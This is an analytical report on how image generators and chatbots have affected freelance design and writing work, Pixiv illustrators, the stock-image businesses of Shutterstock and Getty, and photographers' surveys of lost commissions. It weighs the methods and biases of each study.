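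The data start in July 2021, only about eight months before the first rate rise, so they give a short record of how design posts normally moved. This is a serious concern because Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that in ordinary employment, vacancies in AI-exposed occupations had begun to decline before ChatGPT's release.

The retreat from remote work after the pandemic is another possible confounder. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) finds that the gap a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT disappears after accounting for how much each occupation could be done remotely. That study uses general job postings. On a freelance platform nearly all work is remote, so comparing design with data entry removes most of this effect. It could still affect one check by Demirci and colleagues.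 When they compared writing and coding with jobs that require someone to be physically present, the estimated fall grew from 21% to 31%, as one would expect if clients were also giving up on remote work.

Clients may also have taken their design work elsewhere. If small businesses had switched to Upwork, or started making their own logos from templates in the design tool Canva, their posts would have disappeared and the estimated effect of image generators would have included that loss. Steady visitor numbers do not rule this out, because they cover the whole site.

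The evidence that clients turned to AI is stronger for text than for images. Demirci and colleagues measured how often people searched Google for "ChatGPT" together with each kind of work. Job posts fell about 8% for each standard deviation increase in these searches, so the kinds of work that people most wanted to do with ChatGPT lost the most posts. Demirci and colleagues ran this analysis only for ChatGPT, and the case that clients replaced designers with image generators rests mainly on timing.

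### Competition for the jobs that remain

In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied job posts and bids on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. Clients posted fewer jobs in the kinds of work that ChatGPT could do. Freelancers' bids also fell, but by less than posts, so each remaining job attracted more bidders. Teutloff and colleagues found that applicants per post rose about 22% for substitutable work relative to unaffected work, almost entirely because there were fewer posts.

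Some freelancers moved to other kinds of work. Liu and colleagues found that many went into programming, which paid an average of $345 a job against $239 for other work, and which ChatGPT had made easier to learn. Freelancers with better reviews and higher earnings per bid were the most likely to move. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans, who used about 6.6 million monthly records on 312,143 freelancers. They found that new freelancers joined the platform in large numbers after ChatGPT's launch, while established ones changed how they competed.

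Demirci and colleagues counted job posts, which clients write, so a designer who starts bidding for video jobs does not change their count. In Hui and colleagues' data, however, the same designer may take work from freelancers in the comparison group. That would lower the comparison group's earnings and make the loss to designers look smaller than it was.

Nobody has a good measure of what happened to prices. Teutloff and colleagues conclude that clients' stated budgets did not change, but they estimate a fall of about 12% for substitutable work, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Demirci and colleagues found that, among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, budgets for writing and coding jobs rose 5.7% relative to the comparison jobs. The published version, *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), reports that the remaining writing and coding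 jobs were more complex and better paid. These findings do not mean that freelancers' rates went up, because if clients use AI for the cheapest jobs and keep posting the difficult ones, the average budget rises even when each job pays the same as before.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, held between May and August 2025, when image tools were much better than in the period the platform data covers. Ten of the eleven who worked in design and media used AI. One former designer said his fellow freelancers had an unwritten rule that nobody would make a logo for less than five dollars, but that people now charge one, two or three dollars. He blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then AI and template sites such as Canva.

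Another freelancer described clients who offer less than she asks and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." They may never have tried, because the threat is enough to lower the price. They still hire her, so a study that counts job posts would find no effect even though her income had fallen.

Only three of the 30 freelancers directly described pressure on prices, so the interviews do not show how common it is. Most of the 30 were students, and the researcher found them through friends and Facebook groups. All had active profiles, so the sample excludes anyone whom falling prices had already driven out.

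### What a job post does not measure

A job post shows that a client wanted something done, but not every post leads to a hire. As few as a quarter of the posts collected by Demirci and colleagues did. A client may also post a job to find out what it would cost and then make the picture with AI. That post is still counted, although no freelancer got the work.

Repeat work is harder to track because a business that likes an illustrator can send the next job directly, by private message or email, without a public post. Some direct offers appear in the data, since 28% of the posts in the same study went straight to a chosen freelancer. Others will have been made off the site. Long-standing clients may have kept hiring while one-off clients turned to AI, in which case post counts would exaggerate the loss. But no platform study will record when a long-standing client stops sending private work.

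Hui and colleagues had no data on work outside Upwork either. They cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other. That makes designers less likely to have replaced their Upwork income elsewhere, but it doesn't show what happened to illustrators who never used Upwork.

The study by Demirci and colleagues has an important omission: illustrators who work on commissions such as book covers. In the posts classed as graphic design, the most frequent skills include Photoshop, logo design, website design and WordPress. Half of all the platform's posts had a maximum budget of $168 or less. Such jobs have little in common with a book cover commission, where a publisher may choose an illustrator for a recognisable style and pay for a licence. The study has no separate category for photography,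 so it provides no evidence about wedding or press photographers.

The small jobs still matter to people entering the trade, many of whom build a portfolio on them. But a 10% or 17% fall in posts for low-paid design jobs does not mean that illustrators' income as a whole fell by the same percentage.

### Jobs in research and analysis

None of these studies isolates the work of research analysts. Demirci and colleagues come closest with their writing category, where clients often asked for research and report writing. That category also includes articles, blogs and ghostwriting, which may account for most of its 30% fall, so the fall is weak evidence about research reports.

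Statistical analysis had its own category, but it had only 6,582 posts in two years. The main estimates exclude it because its posts were not moving in parallel with the comparison jobs before ChatGPT. A pooled estimate for statistical analysis, legal work, accounting, social media marketing and search engine optimization showed a rise of about 3% after ChatGPT's launch, which was not statistically significant. That average could hide a decline in statistical analysis, which had far fewer posts than the marketing categories. Even a decline would reveal little about Gartner's clients, who buy year-long access to analysts and private data rather than a single piece of work.

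### Better tools and the Remote Labor Index

The data in all four main studies end between April and September 2023, so they measure the effect of early image generators and the first versions of ChatGPT. There is less evidence from the platforms since then. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported Upwork's own finding that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs. Upwork has an interest in that message, and the finding does not show what designers would have earned without AI.

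AI's abilities have improved greatly since 2023. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

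An estimate from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs clients give to AI now, and the effect today is probably larger. It may not have grown in proportion to the score, because a client's choice depends on whether trying AI is worth the cost. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and running an AI agent and checking its work costs the client $40 in money and time. Trying AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, since 20% of $200 is $40. At a 2.5% success rate, the client would spend $40 to save an expected $5, so they will hire the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, the expected saving is about $83, more than the $40 cost, so the client will try AI first.

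If every client were like this one, demand for freelancers would stay the same as the score rose from 2.5% to 20%, then drop by a fifth at once. Real clients have different costs, so the change would be more gradual. A client who cannot tell a good technical drawing from a bad one would find AI's work hard to check, and might keep hiring a professional even if AI succeeded most of the time. But a client who needs ten rough ideas for a poster can check them at a glance.

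The index also uses a fixed set of projects, so it cannot show whether clients order more pictures as prices fall, or whether they hire designers for any of the extra work.

Demand can also fall when AI cannot finish the job. Clients cut back on writing posts in 2023, long before any agent could complete many of the projects in the index, because they could use a chatbot's draft and do the rest themselves. A web developer in the Bangladeshi interviews said clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. The index would count such a project as a failure for AI, even though the freelancer lost more than half of the work.

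## Pictures posted and sold online: Pixiv and the stock-image market

A job post shows what a client wanted to order. Sites where artists publish or sell finished pictures provide evidence on later outcomes: how many pictures humans make, how many of those buyers choose, and how much the artists earn. Each can fall without the others. For example, artists may post less for free but sell as much as before. Buyers may also choose fewer human-made pictures while the remaining sellers earn more because many others have left.

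### NovelAI's arrival on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site for sharing art in the style of anime and manga, with more than 100 million registered users. Viewing is free, and artists use the site to find fans who will subscribe to their work, order a picture or buy a printed book. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its writing service, NovelAI, with plans starting at $10 a month. The generator was much better at anime and manga art than earlier tools, and users soon posted large numbers of AI pictures on Pixiv.

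*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists from April 2021 to March 2023, all of whom had posted before the AI tool's launch. In November 2022 AI generated about 22% of new illustrations but 4% of new comics. The tool gave a different result each time, so it could draw one good picture of a character but could not keep the same face and clothes across a page of panels. The study controls for changes in the popularity of each franchise, such as Pokémon.

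After the launch, illustrators' output fell 10.1% relative to that of comic artists. Allowing for the margin of error, the relative drop was between about 5% and 15%. The two groups' output had moved together in the eight months before the launch. Most people post on Pixiv without pay, so clients' budgets and interest rates, which make the freelance studies harder to interpret, matter much less here.

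Only 0.49% of established illustrators and 0.27% of established comic artists went on to post mostly AI pictures, although the study cannot detect artists who used AI for a sketch and finished the picture by hand. Newcomers posted about 90% of the AI pictures. Illustrators who joined after the launch to post AI work uploaded about 15 pictures a month each, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Established artists were therefore competing mainly with new arrivals who could produce far more.

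### Comic artists as the comparison group

AI probably affected comic artists too. A few comics were AI-made, and about a fifth of the people the study counts as comic artists also posted many illustrations. If AI reduced comic artists' output, the estimated loss to illustrators is too small. A 3% reduction, for example, would mean that the true fall for illustrators was nearly 13%. But comics may also have gained from AI, if viewers tired of generated pictures spent more time reading them, and then the estimate would be too large.

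Conventions also gave comics a separate boost, because many comic artists sell self-published books there and post sample pages to advertise them. Kim and colleagues attribute an unusual gap between comics and illustrations in the August 2022 figures to Comic Market, the largest of these events, which held its first summer edition since the pandemic that month.

This matters for one of the study's best-known results. After the launch, illustrators who regularly linked to paid services posted 14.3% less relative to comic artists who did the same, while other illustrators posted 9.4% less relative to other comic artists. The larger drop doesn't by itself show that AI did most harm to people with money at stake, because comic artists with paid links raised their output by about 12% relative to other comic artists. The same estimates imply that illustrators with paid links kept up their output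 about 6% better than other illustrators did. The 14.3% figure therefore partly reflects how well commercial comic artists were doing, which a revival of conventions could explain without AI.

Raw counts also suggest some caution. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2023) analysed 15.2 million works posted on Pixiv between January 2022 and January 2024. People with accounts at least five years old, about a third of active creators, stayed as active as before. The number of people who joined to post human-made art fell by about 4%, from 69,326 in the first four months of 2022 to 66,463 in the same months of 2023. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether activity would otherwise have grown. Still, some of the 10.1% may have come from comic artists posting more rather than illustrators posting less.

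However, Kim and colleagues may understate the decline, because they follow each artist only from the first post to the last. An artist who quit in October 2022 isn't counted as posting nothing in the months that followed, so the study misses that loss. If AI made more illustrators than comic artists quit, the true fall in human illustrations was larger than 10.1%.

### The most productive illustrators

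The effect varied with how much people had posted before the launch. The busiest 1% of illustrators, who had posted at least 12 pictures a month, cut their output by about 15%. The rest of the more active half cut theirs by 7% to 10%, while the less active half posted about 7% more.

The average is still negative because the method estimates the change in the number of posts, so someone who posts 12 pictures a month counts about twelve times as much as someone who posts one. The number of human-made pictures can therefore fall by a tenth while most illustrators post as much as before or slightly more.

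Kim and colleagues suggest that less active artists may have used AI for first sketches or finishing touches, though they call this speculative. Busy artists may also have had more reason to cut back when their bookmarks fell, since someone who posts every other day is probably trying to build an audience, while someone who draws one picture a month for pleasure can ignore the drop.

Earlier studies of photographers and digital artists selected by a site's editors found falls of 21% to 38%. Kim and colleagues conclude that samples of successful artists overstate the average effect. They are probably right about how many people cut back. The comparison is loose, though, because the earlier studies looked at different events, including the use of artists' pictures to train AI, which can lead people to withdraw work even when they face no competition. Kim and colleagues also ranked artists by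 how often they posted, which doesn't necessarily reflect their popularity. If a few popular artists earn most of the money, studying only them may give a better estimate of the effect on the trade's income, but a worse estimate of the effect on its members.

### Bookmarks and income

Bookmarks are the study's measure of viewers' attention. After the launch, each human-made illustration received 28.5% to 32.4% fewer new bookmarks a month, relative to comics. Wei and Tyson's figures support this. They found that new works rose by half while views and comments did not, and that by April 2023 AI pictures received 32% of bookmarks. If total bookmarks had also stayed flat, human pictures would have lost about a third of theirs.

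Differences between franchises greatly strengthen the case that AI caused this loss. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the number of AI illustrations newcomers posted each month by the number of illustrations posted before the launch. The ratio was highest, around 0.6, for the video game *Genshin Impact* and close to zero for the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An increase in the ratio from zero to 0.6 roughly halved the bookmarks per post, a pattern that a busy convention season would not easily produce. The same increase cut the number of posts by about 8%, but this link is much weaker, since a slope that steep would appear by chance about one time in 13.

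Illustrators lost about 30% of the attention on each picture and reduced their output by 10%. Kim and colleagues could not observe earnings, and the effect on income could be larger or smaller than either figure. Bookmarks are free, only 2.3% of illustrators regularly linked to a paid service, and many artists also sell through other sites. Fans who pay every month are probably the most attached to a particular artist and the least likely to accept a generated substitute. Fanbox, the subscription service linked to Pixiv, banned AI work in May 2023, which protected subscription income there from direct competition. But artists find new subscribers among casual viewers, so a loss of attention may take a year or more to reduce their earnings.

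Illustrators whose subjects attracted the most AI pictures adapted by dropping some of the tags that AI users favoured and drawing characters from slightly more franchises. The study covers only the first six months after the launch, so it could not show whether these changes protected them. Image generators have since become much better at keeping a character consistent, so comics would make a worse comparison group today.

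### A marketplace that admitted AI pictures

Viewing pictures on Pixiv is free, so it provides no evidence on what buyers choose. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large site that sells stock images, ready-made pictures that anyone can license. In December 2022 the site began accepting AI pictures if sellers labelled them, but it excluded them from some categories, mainly pictures for editorial use. This let the researchers compare categories with and without AI.

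*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) summarises results from a sample of 3.2 million pictures and 62,000 sellers. In the categories open to AI, 78% more pictures arrived each month than in those closed to it, and the number of active sellers was 88% higher. Almost all of the increase came from sellers who used AI. The number of sellers who did not use it fell by 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, but buyers bought fewer human-made pictures.

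These results show that the market for pictures grew because buyers wanted more once they had more to choose from. AI pictures accounted for all of that growth and replaced some human-made ones.

Sales grew more slowly than the number of sellers. If 88% more sellers share 39% more sales, the average seller makes about 26% fewer sales. This figure is rough, because a newcomer who uploads hundreds of generated pictures may sell none of them. The average human seller made fewer sales only if total sales of human pictures fell by more than 23%, the drop in the number of human sellers. If buyers took 10% fewer human pictures, each remaining human seller would sell about 17% more on average, and if buyers took 30% fewer, each would sell about 9% less.

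Quality improved, including among pictures made without AI. Goldberg attributes this partly to weaker human artists leaving, which raises the average even if no remaining artist gets better. That is good for buyers, but the average human picture can improve while many artists lose their income from the site.

The range of pictures on offer also widened. Wei and Tyson found the opposite on Pixiv, where new works became concentrated in fewer themes after AI arrived, mostly adult pictures and female characters. Both results can be right. A generated picture of an unusual subject gives buyers in an image marketplace something they could not get before, whereas many newcomers to Pixiv used AI to make more of what was already popular.

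The categories closed to AI are an imperfect comparison. A photographer who finds the AI categories crowded may upload more news pictures, which would increase the number of human sellers in the closed categories and exaggerate the 23% fall. The 39% rise in sales may include buyers who came from rival sites, so it does not prove that people bought more stock pictures overall. The study also misses customers who stop buying stock images because they now generate their own. If they leave the open and closed categories at the same rate, the comparison won't show the loss at all.

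### Shutterstock's falling sales

Company accounts include that loss, but it cannot be separated there from other causes. Shutterstock is one of the largest sellers of stock images, mostly by subscription, and pays contributors a royalty when customers license their work. Shutterstock (2026) reported that 2025 revenue from this business, which it calls Content, rose 4% to $786.7 million. The rise came only from Envato, another seller of creative material, which Shutterstock bought in July 2024. Envato's sales therefore counted for all of 2025 but less than half of 2024.

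The table starts in 2025, when every quarter includes Envato. The figures come from that release, from Shutterstock (2026) for the second quarter of 2026, and from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), a summary of the company's latest filing. The remaining revenue figures are the half-year and full-year totals minus the reported quarters.

| Quarter | Content revenue | Subscribers | Paid downloads | Data, Distribution and Services revenue |
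|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $202.9 million | 1,079,000 | 120.9 million | $39.7 million |
| Second, 2025 | $199.8 million | 1,073,000 | 112.6 million | $67.2 million |
| Third, 2025 | $194.4 million | 1,060,000 | 111.7 million | $65.7 million |
| Fourth, 2025 | $189.6 million | 1,032,000 | 107.9 million | $30.7 million |
| First, 2026 | $178.1 million | 993,000 | 104.1 million | $21.0 million |
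| Second, 2026 | $165.7 million | 951,000 | 98.7 million | $56.1 million |
| Third, 2026 | $158.1 million | 890,000 | 90.9 million | $15.8 million |

Shutterstock's content revenue has fallen in every quarter, and the fall is getting steeper. It was 11% lower than a year earlier at the end of 2025 and 19% lower in the third quarter of 2026. Downloads also fell 19% in that quarter, so revenue per download hardly changed, at about $1.74.

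A growing loss of customers as image generators improve is consistent with substitution, and stock pictures are easier to replace than almost anything else that photographers and illustrators sell. Forrester's decline slowed over the same period. Shutterstock blames weakness in winning new customers, which also fits substitution, because a small business that needs its first picture for a website can now generate one without opening a stock-image account.

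Shutterstock also had other problems. It spent 18 months waiting for a merger that failed. It was cutting costs, and it spent 16% less on sales and marketing in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which would reduce new customers even without AI. In the same quarter it paid $35 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into how it signed up subscribers and let them cancel. If it has since made cancelling easier, some subscribers who had wanted to leave for years will have done so. It also competes with Adobe and Canva, which offer stock pictures alongside their editing software.

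Shutterstock has also earned income from AI by selling pictures and their descriptions to companies that train AI models. The last column of the table includes these sales. Revenue in that column grew 16% in 2025 to $203.3 million, mainly because of these deals, and for a while it seemed possible that AI developers' money would make up for lost customers. In the four quarters to September 2026, however, the column's revenue was about $124 million, down from about $210 million in the previous four quarters. Shutterstock books the revenue when it delivers the data, so quarterly figures vary widely, but a fall of about 40% over a full year is hard to explain by timing. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue in the column fell by $50 million from a year earlier, more than the $36 million fall in Content revenue.

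### Getty Images

Getty Images sells creative pictures, which are stock images for advertisements and websites, and editorial pictures, which cover news, sport and entertainment. An AI image generator can make a picture of a smiling nurse but cannot photograph a particular football match, so substitution should reduce creative revenue first.

No single quarter of Getty Images' results can show whether AI is hurting creative pictures more than editorial ones. In the second quarter of 2026, creative revenue fell 2.6% to $127.4 million while editorial revenue rose 9.2% to $96.5 million (Getty Images, 2026). In the third quarter of 2025, creative revenue rose 8.4% and editorial revenue fell 3.7%, according to Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Q3* (2025). Big events explain much of the difference. Some of Getty's subscriptions cover both kinds of picture, and the company divides the revenue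 according to what customers use. Barchart's *5 Must-Read Analyst Questions From Getty Images's Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that creative revenue benefited when usage returned to normal after the previous year's Olympics. The football World Cup, which began in June 2026, probably helped editorial revenue in the second quarter of that year.

In the year to June 2026, Getty had 636,000 paying customers, 10% fewer than the year before. The number on annual subscriptions fell 25%, from 321,000 to 240,000. Yet revenue from annual subscriptions rose about 7% in the second quarter, because the remaining customers paid much more on average. Getty was losing small customers and keeping large ones. It named iStock, its cheaper site for small businesses, and advertising agencies as weak areas.

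Small customers are also the most likely to use a free or cheap generator. Large companies have more reason to pay for pictures with legal protection, and newspaper picture editors need real ones. This may explain why Shutterstock, which depends more on small customers, has done so much worse. Agencies and film and television companies had also been buying less for other reasons. Getty's managers said that production had never fully recovered from the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors.

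Getty filed for bankruptcy protection on 21 October 2026, but this is weak evidence of lost demand. Law360's *Getty Images Files Ch. 11 Case With More Than $1B Of Debt* describes a plan that will bring in $533 million of new investment and already had most creditors' support. Before interest, tax and some other costs, the company was earning 27 cents on each dollar of sales. It had $2.1 billion of debt in June, including money borrowed for the merger. It had also just paid $110.9 million after losing a court case over warrants, which are rights to buy its shares. With less debt and the same customers, Getty would probably not have needed protection.

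Getty does not report AI data licences separately. They would appear under "Other" revenue, which fell from $15.7 million to $5.2 million in a year, too little to make up for a serious loss of customers.

### What the merger inquiry concluded

Getty and Shutterstock agreed to merge in January 2025. To judge whether the combined company would face enough competition, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether AI pictures compete with stock pictures. The CMA was initially concerned about competition in the supply of stock images. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it dropped this concern in February 2026, citing the growing effect of generative AI and strong rivals such as Adobe and Canva.

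The UK Competition and Markets Authority's final report, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), found in May that the merger would harm competition in editorial pictures in the UK but not in stock images worldwide. The regulator would approve the deal only if Shutterstock's editorial business was sold. Getty refused those terms and ended the agreement on 7 July.

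The conclusion is useful because the CMA had the power to collect evidence from competitors, and because it distinguished stock from editorial pictures, as AI's abilities would suggest. But Getty and Shutterstock stood to gain from convincing the CMA that AI was a strong rival. The finding is also partly a forecast. When the deal collapsed, the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* said AI firms "will increasingly compete" with the two libraries. The finding is better evidence that customers can switch to AI than of how many have done so.

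### Which changes are older than image generators

Stock photography was already a poor way to earn a living before 2022. Shutterstock had been selling cheap subscriptions since the 2000s, and Unsplash, which Getty now owns, has offered free pictures since 2013. Both pushed down the price of ordinary pictures long before generative AI. Low payments per download today are therefore not a sign of AI's effect, and Shutterstock's steady price over the past year suggests that AI has not yet pushed payments much lower.

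Cheap licences and free pictures had existed for years, so they do not obviously explain why downloads recently fell by 19% in a single year. Canva's growth might explain it, as might Shutterstock's own troubles. AI very probably caused part of the fall, but the accounts do not show how much.

### What contributors receive

The income of the people who make the pictures is the outcome with the least evidence. According to its accounts, Shutterstock owed contributors $98.3 million at the end of June 2026, up from $94.2 million six months earlier. This increase doesn't show that their income rose, because the balance is royalties they have earned but not yet received. It can grow because Shutterstock pays later or because contributors leave money in their accounts.

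Getty promised during its restructuring to keep paying contributors as usual. Schrader (2026), in *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware*, reported that the company told them to expect that month's royalties by 30 October. This addresses whether the bankruptcy will delay payments, but doesn't show whether royalties are shrinking.

According to Getty, its collection grew from 591 million to 625 million images between June 2025 and June 2026, while annual paid downloads fell from 93 million to 90 million. Downloads per image therefore fell by about 8%, to roughly one a year for every seven images. By this rough estimate, a photographer who added nothing to a typical portfolio would have sold about 8% less, although Getty's total downloads fell by only 3%. The estimate leaves out editorial subscriptions, and the downloads include videos. Sales per image fall on any site where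 the library grows faster than sales. This can happen without AI pictures, since human contributors also add to the library, but a site that accepts AI pictures can grow its library much faster.

Most photographers and illustrators earn little from stock images. A wedding photographer may hardly notice losing all of a small royalty income, while a specialist who has spent twenty years building a library of food pictures could lose most of their income. The companies' totals combine these cases and exclude commissions, which are the larger source of income for most photographers and illustrators.

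## What photographers and illustrators report in surveys

Most commissions are private agreements between a client and a photographer or illustrator, and no public record shows how many there are or why one fell through. Trade bodies and researchers therefore survey photographers and illustrators. Their answers can cover income that stock-image accounts and freelance platforms leave out, but the results depend on who replies and why they think they lost a job.

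### The Association of Photographers' figures

The Association of Photographers, a British trade body, surveyed its roughly 3,000 members about generative AI in September 2024, early 2025 and January 2026. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* reported that 20% of members, about 600 people, answered the latest survey, and 58% of them said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. The losses averaged £34,900 a person, up from £14,400 a year earlier, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). Respondents licensed 65% fewer commissioned images, yet their income rose by 10%.

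These photographers are not typical of the profession. Isabelle Doran, the association's chief executive, told a House of Lords committee in November 2025 that England and Wales have about 50,000 professional photographers, so her members make up at most 6% of them. She put members' average turnover at about £105,000 a year before costs (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). In London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity*, Doran says most members work in advertising, design and editorial. The results are therefore a poor guide to photographers who make their living from weddings and family portraits.

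The survey was also probably much smaller than the headlines suggest. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) says respondents licensed a total of 1.8 million commissioned images in the 2025 survey and 628,000 in 2026. The averages were 10,500 and 4,800 images each, which implies about 171 respondents in 2025 and 131 in 2026. Press reports also give seven results to one decimal place, such as the 98.4% who want compensation from AI companies, and these are all consistent with 129 replies. Exactly 600 replies could not produce 98.4%.

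If 129 people replied, that is about 4% of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members. The membership includes students, assistants and agents, according to the association's press release *Brave New World?* (2026), so the 20% response rate may be correct for some smaller group.

The 65% fall in licensed images compares totals from two groups of different sizes. The fall per person was 54%, still far steeper than the 19% drop in downloads that Shutterstock reported in its worst recent quarter. But the 2026 group is so small that one photographer who licensed 200,000 images would raise its average by about 1,500.

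Photographers may also have caused some of the fall themselves by showing fewer images online, which leaves clients fewer to find and license. Respondents had an average of 9,000 publicly visible images on their websites, down from 14,000. The association thinks the most likely reason is fear that AI companies will copy the images.

### How losses and income can rise together

A photographer who earned £100,000 last year and £110,000 this year, but missed a £20,000 job because the client used AI, can truthfully report both a 10% rise in income and a £20,000 loss. Unlike the income, which was actually received, the loss depends on the photographer's own guess at what they would have earned if the client hadn't used AI.

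The association confuses the two in its press release, where it describes income as "down by 142%". Income cannot fall by more than 100%. The 142% is the increase in the average loss that photographers claimed.

That £34,900 average probably rests on very few answers. PetaPixel printed the total claimed loss as £1,012 million, but its conversion to $1.4 million shows that the total must be £1.012 million, which is 29 people at £34,900 each. About 75 of the 129 respondents would have said they had lost work, so fewer than half of those gave a figure, and people with one large, obvious loss are the most likely to give one. Spread over all 129 respondents, the total is about £7,800 each. If all 75 lost £34,900 on average, the average across the 129 would be about £20,300. PhotoWorkout's estimate of £104.7 million for the whole membership multiplies £34,900 by 3,000, which includes students and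 photographers who reported losing nothing.

Turnover figures also make £34,900 look too high for the average member. If turnover was £105,000 in 2025 and rose by 10%, it reached £115,500. With the claimed losses added back for both years, turnover without AI would have risen 26% in one year, from £119,400 to £150,400. A few photographers may grow that fast, but it is hard to believe that a whole association would on average.

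Some claimed losses also include other people's pay. Doran read the Lords committee a comment from a member who had seen a drop of £100,000, of which about £20,000 was for photography. The rest would have paid for studio equipment, a producer, a stylist and post-production. Those people lost work too, but the photographer's own income fell by much less than £100,000. Doran put the cost of an average shoot at between £29,000 and £100,000, so the average claimed loss is roughly the cost of one small shoot.

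The 10% rise in income is also hard to interpret, because people who have given up photography no longer answer the survey. If three photographers earn £20,000, £60,000 and £100,000, their average is £60,000. If the lowest earner quits, the average rises to £80,000, although neither of the others earns any more. Something like this may be happening among illustrators. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a survey of 1,500 illustrators in which median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the United States and the UK but fell for part-timers.

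The income figure is more reliable than the loss figure because photographers keep accounts of what they earn but can only estimate what they missed. The rise in income is reasonable evidence against a general collapse among the association's established members. The loss figure is better evidence that some of them have lost expensive jobs than of the membership's total losses.

### From 12% to 92%

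Even if 600 members did reply, the survey alone cannot establish how many of the 3,000 have lost work to AI. With 348 respondents having lost work, the true share could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 2,400 members who didn't reply had lost any, to 92%, if all of them had. With 129 replies, the range is 2.5% to 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but where the true share falls within the range depends on who chose to reply.

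Differences in response rates can greatly distort a survey's results. Suppose an association has 3,000 members, of whom 900 believe they have lost work to AI. Those 900 have a good reason to answer a survey about AI, and 39% of them do, compared with 12% of the other 2,100. The association receives 351 replies from the first group and 252 from the second. It reports that 58% of respondents have lost work to AI, although only 30% of all its members believe they have.

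Some of those 900 are also wrong about why they lost work. Photographers sometimes know that AI took a job. Doran says clients have asked some of her members to pitch against an AI proposal. Others know only that the work has stopped. An illustrator told Creative Boom that his Instagram messages used to bring steady enquiries about album covers and beer labels, but that the past year had been "a ghost town". He cannot tell whether those clients turned to AI, found another illustrator or ran out of money. Suppose 300 of the 900 lost the job to a cheaper photographer or a cancelled campaign, while 150 of the other 2,100 lost one to AI without hearing about it. Then 750 of the 3,000 actually lost work to AI, or 25%.

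The survey also doesn't count jobs lost for other reasons, so it can't show what share of the losses were due to AI. If the 750 lost three jobs each to AI, that makes 2,250 jobs. That would be 7.5% of the total if all 3,000 members together lost 30,000 jobs that year for any reason, but half if they lost 4,500. The association would report 58% in both cases. Photographers also lost pitches and clients every year before AI, so a fair estimate would need the same count for earlier years.

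Factors other than AI have also strongly affected these trades. CREATe's *New Report* (2024), based on a University of Glasgow survey of 1,451 British visual artists, found that their median self-employed income fell 47.5% after inflation between 2010 and 2023. Image generators were widely available for only the last year or so of that period. Artists whose income has been falling for a decade may now blame AI for a decline that began before it.

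The trend in the association's surveys gives reason to suspect that the mix of respondents changed. The share who had lost work rose from 30% in September 2024 to 58% five months later, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, and was still 58% in January 2026. Image generators improved throughout, so they do not obviously explain a sudden near doubling followed by no change. The early 2025 survey ran as the UK government was closing a consultation on AI and copyright. Doran's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* describes the association holding a town hall for members in January 2025 and drafting letters for them to send to their MPs. A campaign like that could easily bring in more replies from photographers who felt harmed.

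The share of photographers reporting a loss could also have changed even though both surveys put it at 58%. With about 171 replies in one year and 129 in the next, the margin of error on the difference is around 11 percentage points. Alternatively, the same kinds of photographer, mainly those in advertising, may be losing more work to AI, which would raise the average loss but not the share who report one.

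### *Brave New World?* and its older surveys

In January 2026 the photographers' association, the Association of Illustrators, the Society of Authors, the Independent Society of Musicians and the performers' union Equity published *Brave New World?*, a report calling for stricter rules on AI training. It draws on surveys of more than 10,000 people in several trades. The surveys were done separately and on different dates, so a single figure for all of them means little.

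The figures for illustrators are among the oldest. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* cites the report's finding that 37% of the Society of Authors' illustrators had earned less because of AI and 26% had lost commissions. The same percentages appear in downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators*, about a January 2024 survey. That survey had 787 replies from writers, translators and illustrators combined, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. The £14,000 loss per photographer that Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* quotes from the report comes from the photographers' 2025 survey, not the one published that week.

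Surveying more people doesn't correct for who chooses to reply. In the invented association, members who thought they had lost work were about three times as likely to respond as the others, and a survey of 10,000 people with the same imbalance would also give 58%. Recruitment for at least one of these surveys made an imbalance likely. A notice in The Unsigned Guide invited all musicians, composers and people in the music industry to take a two-minute survey about AI, so the respondents were people who saw the notice and cared enough to click.

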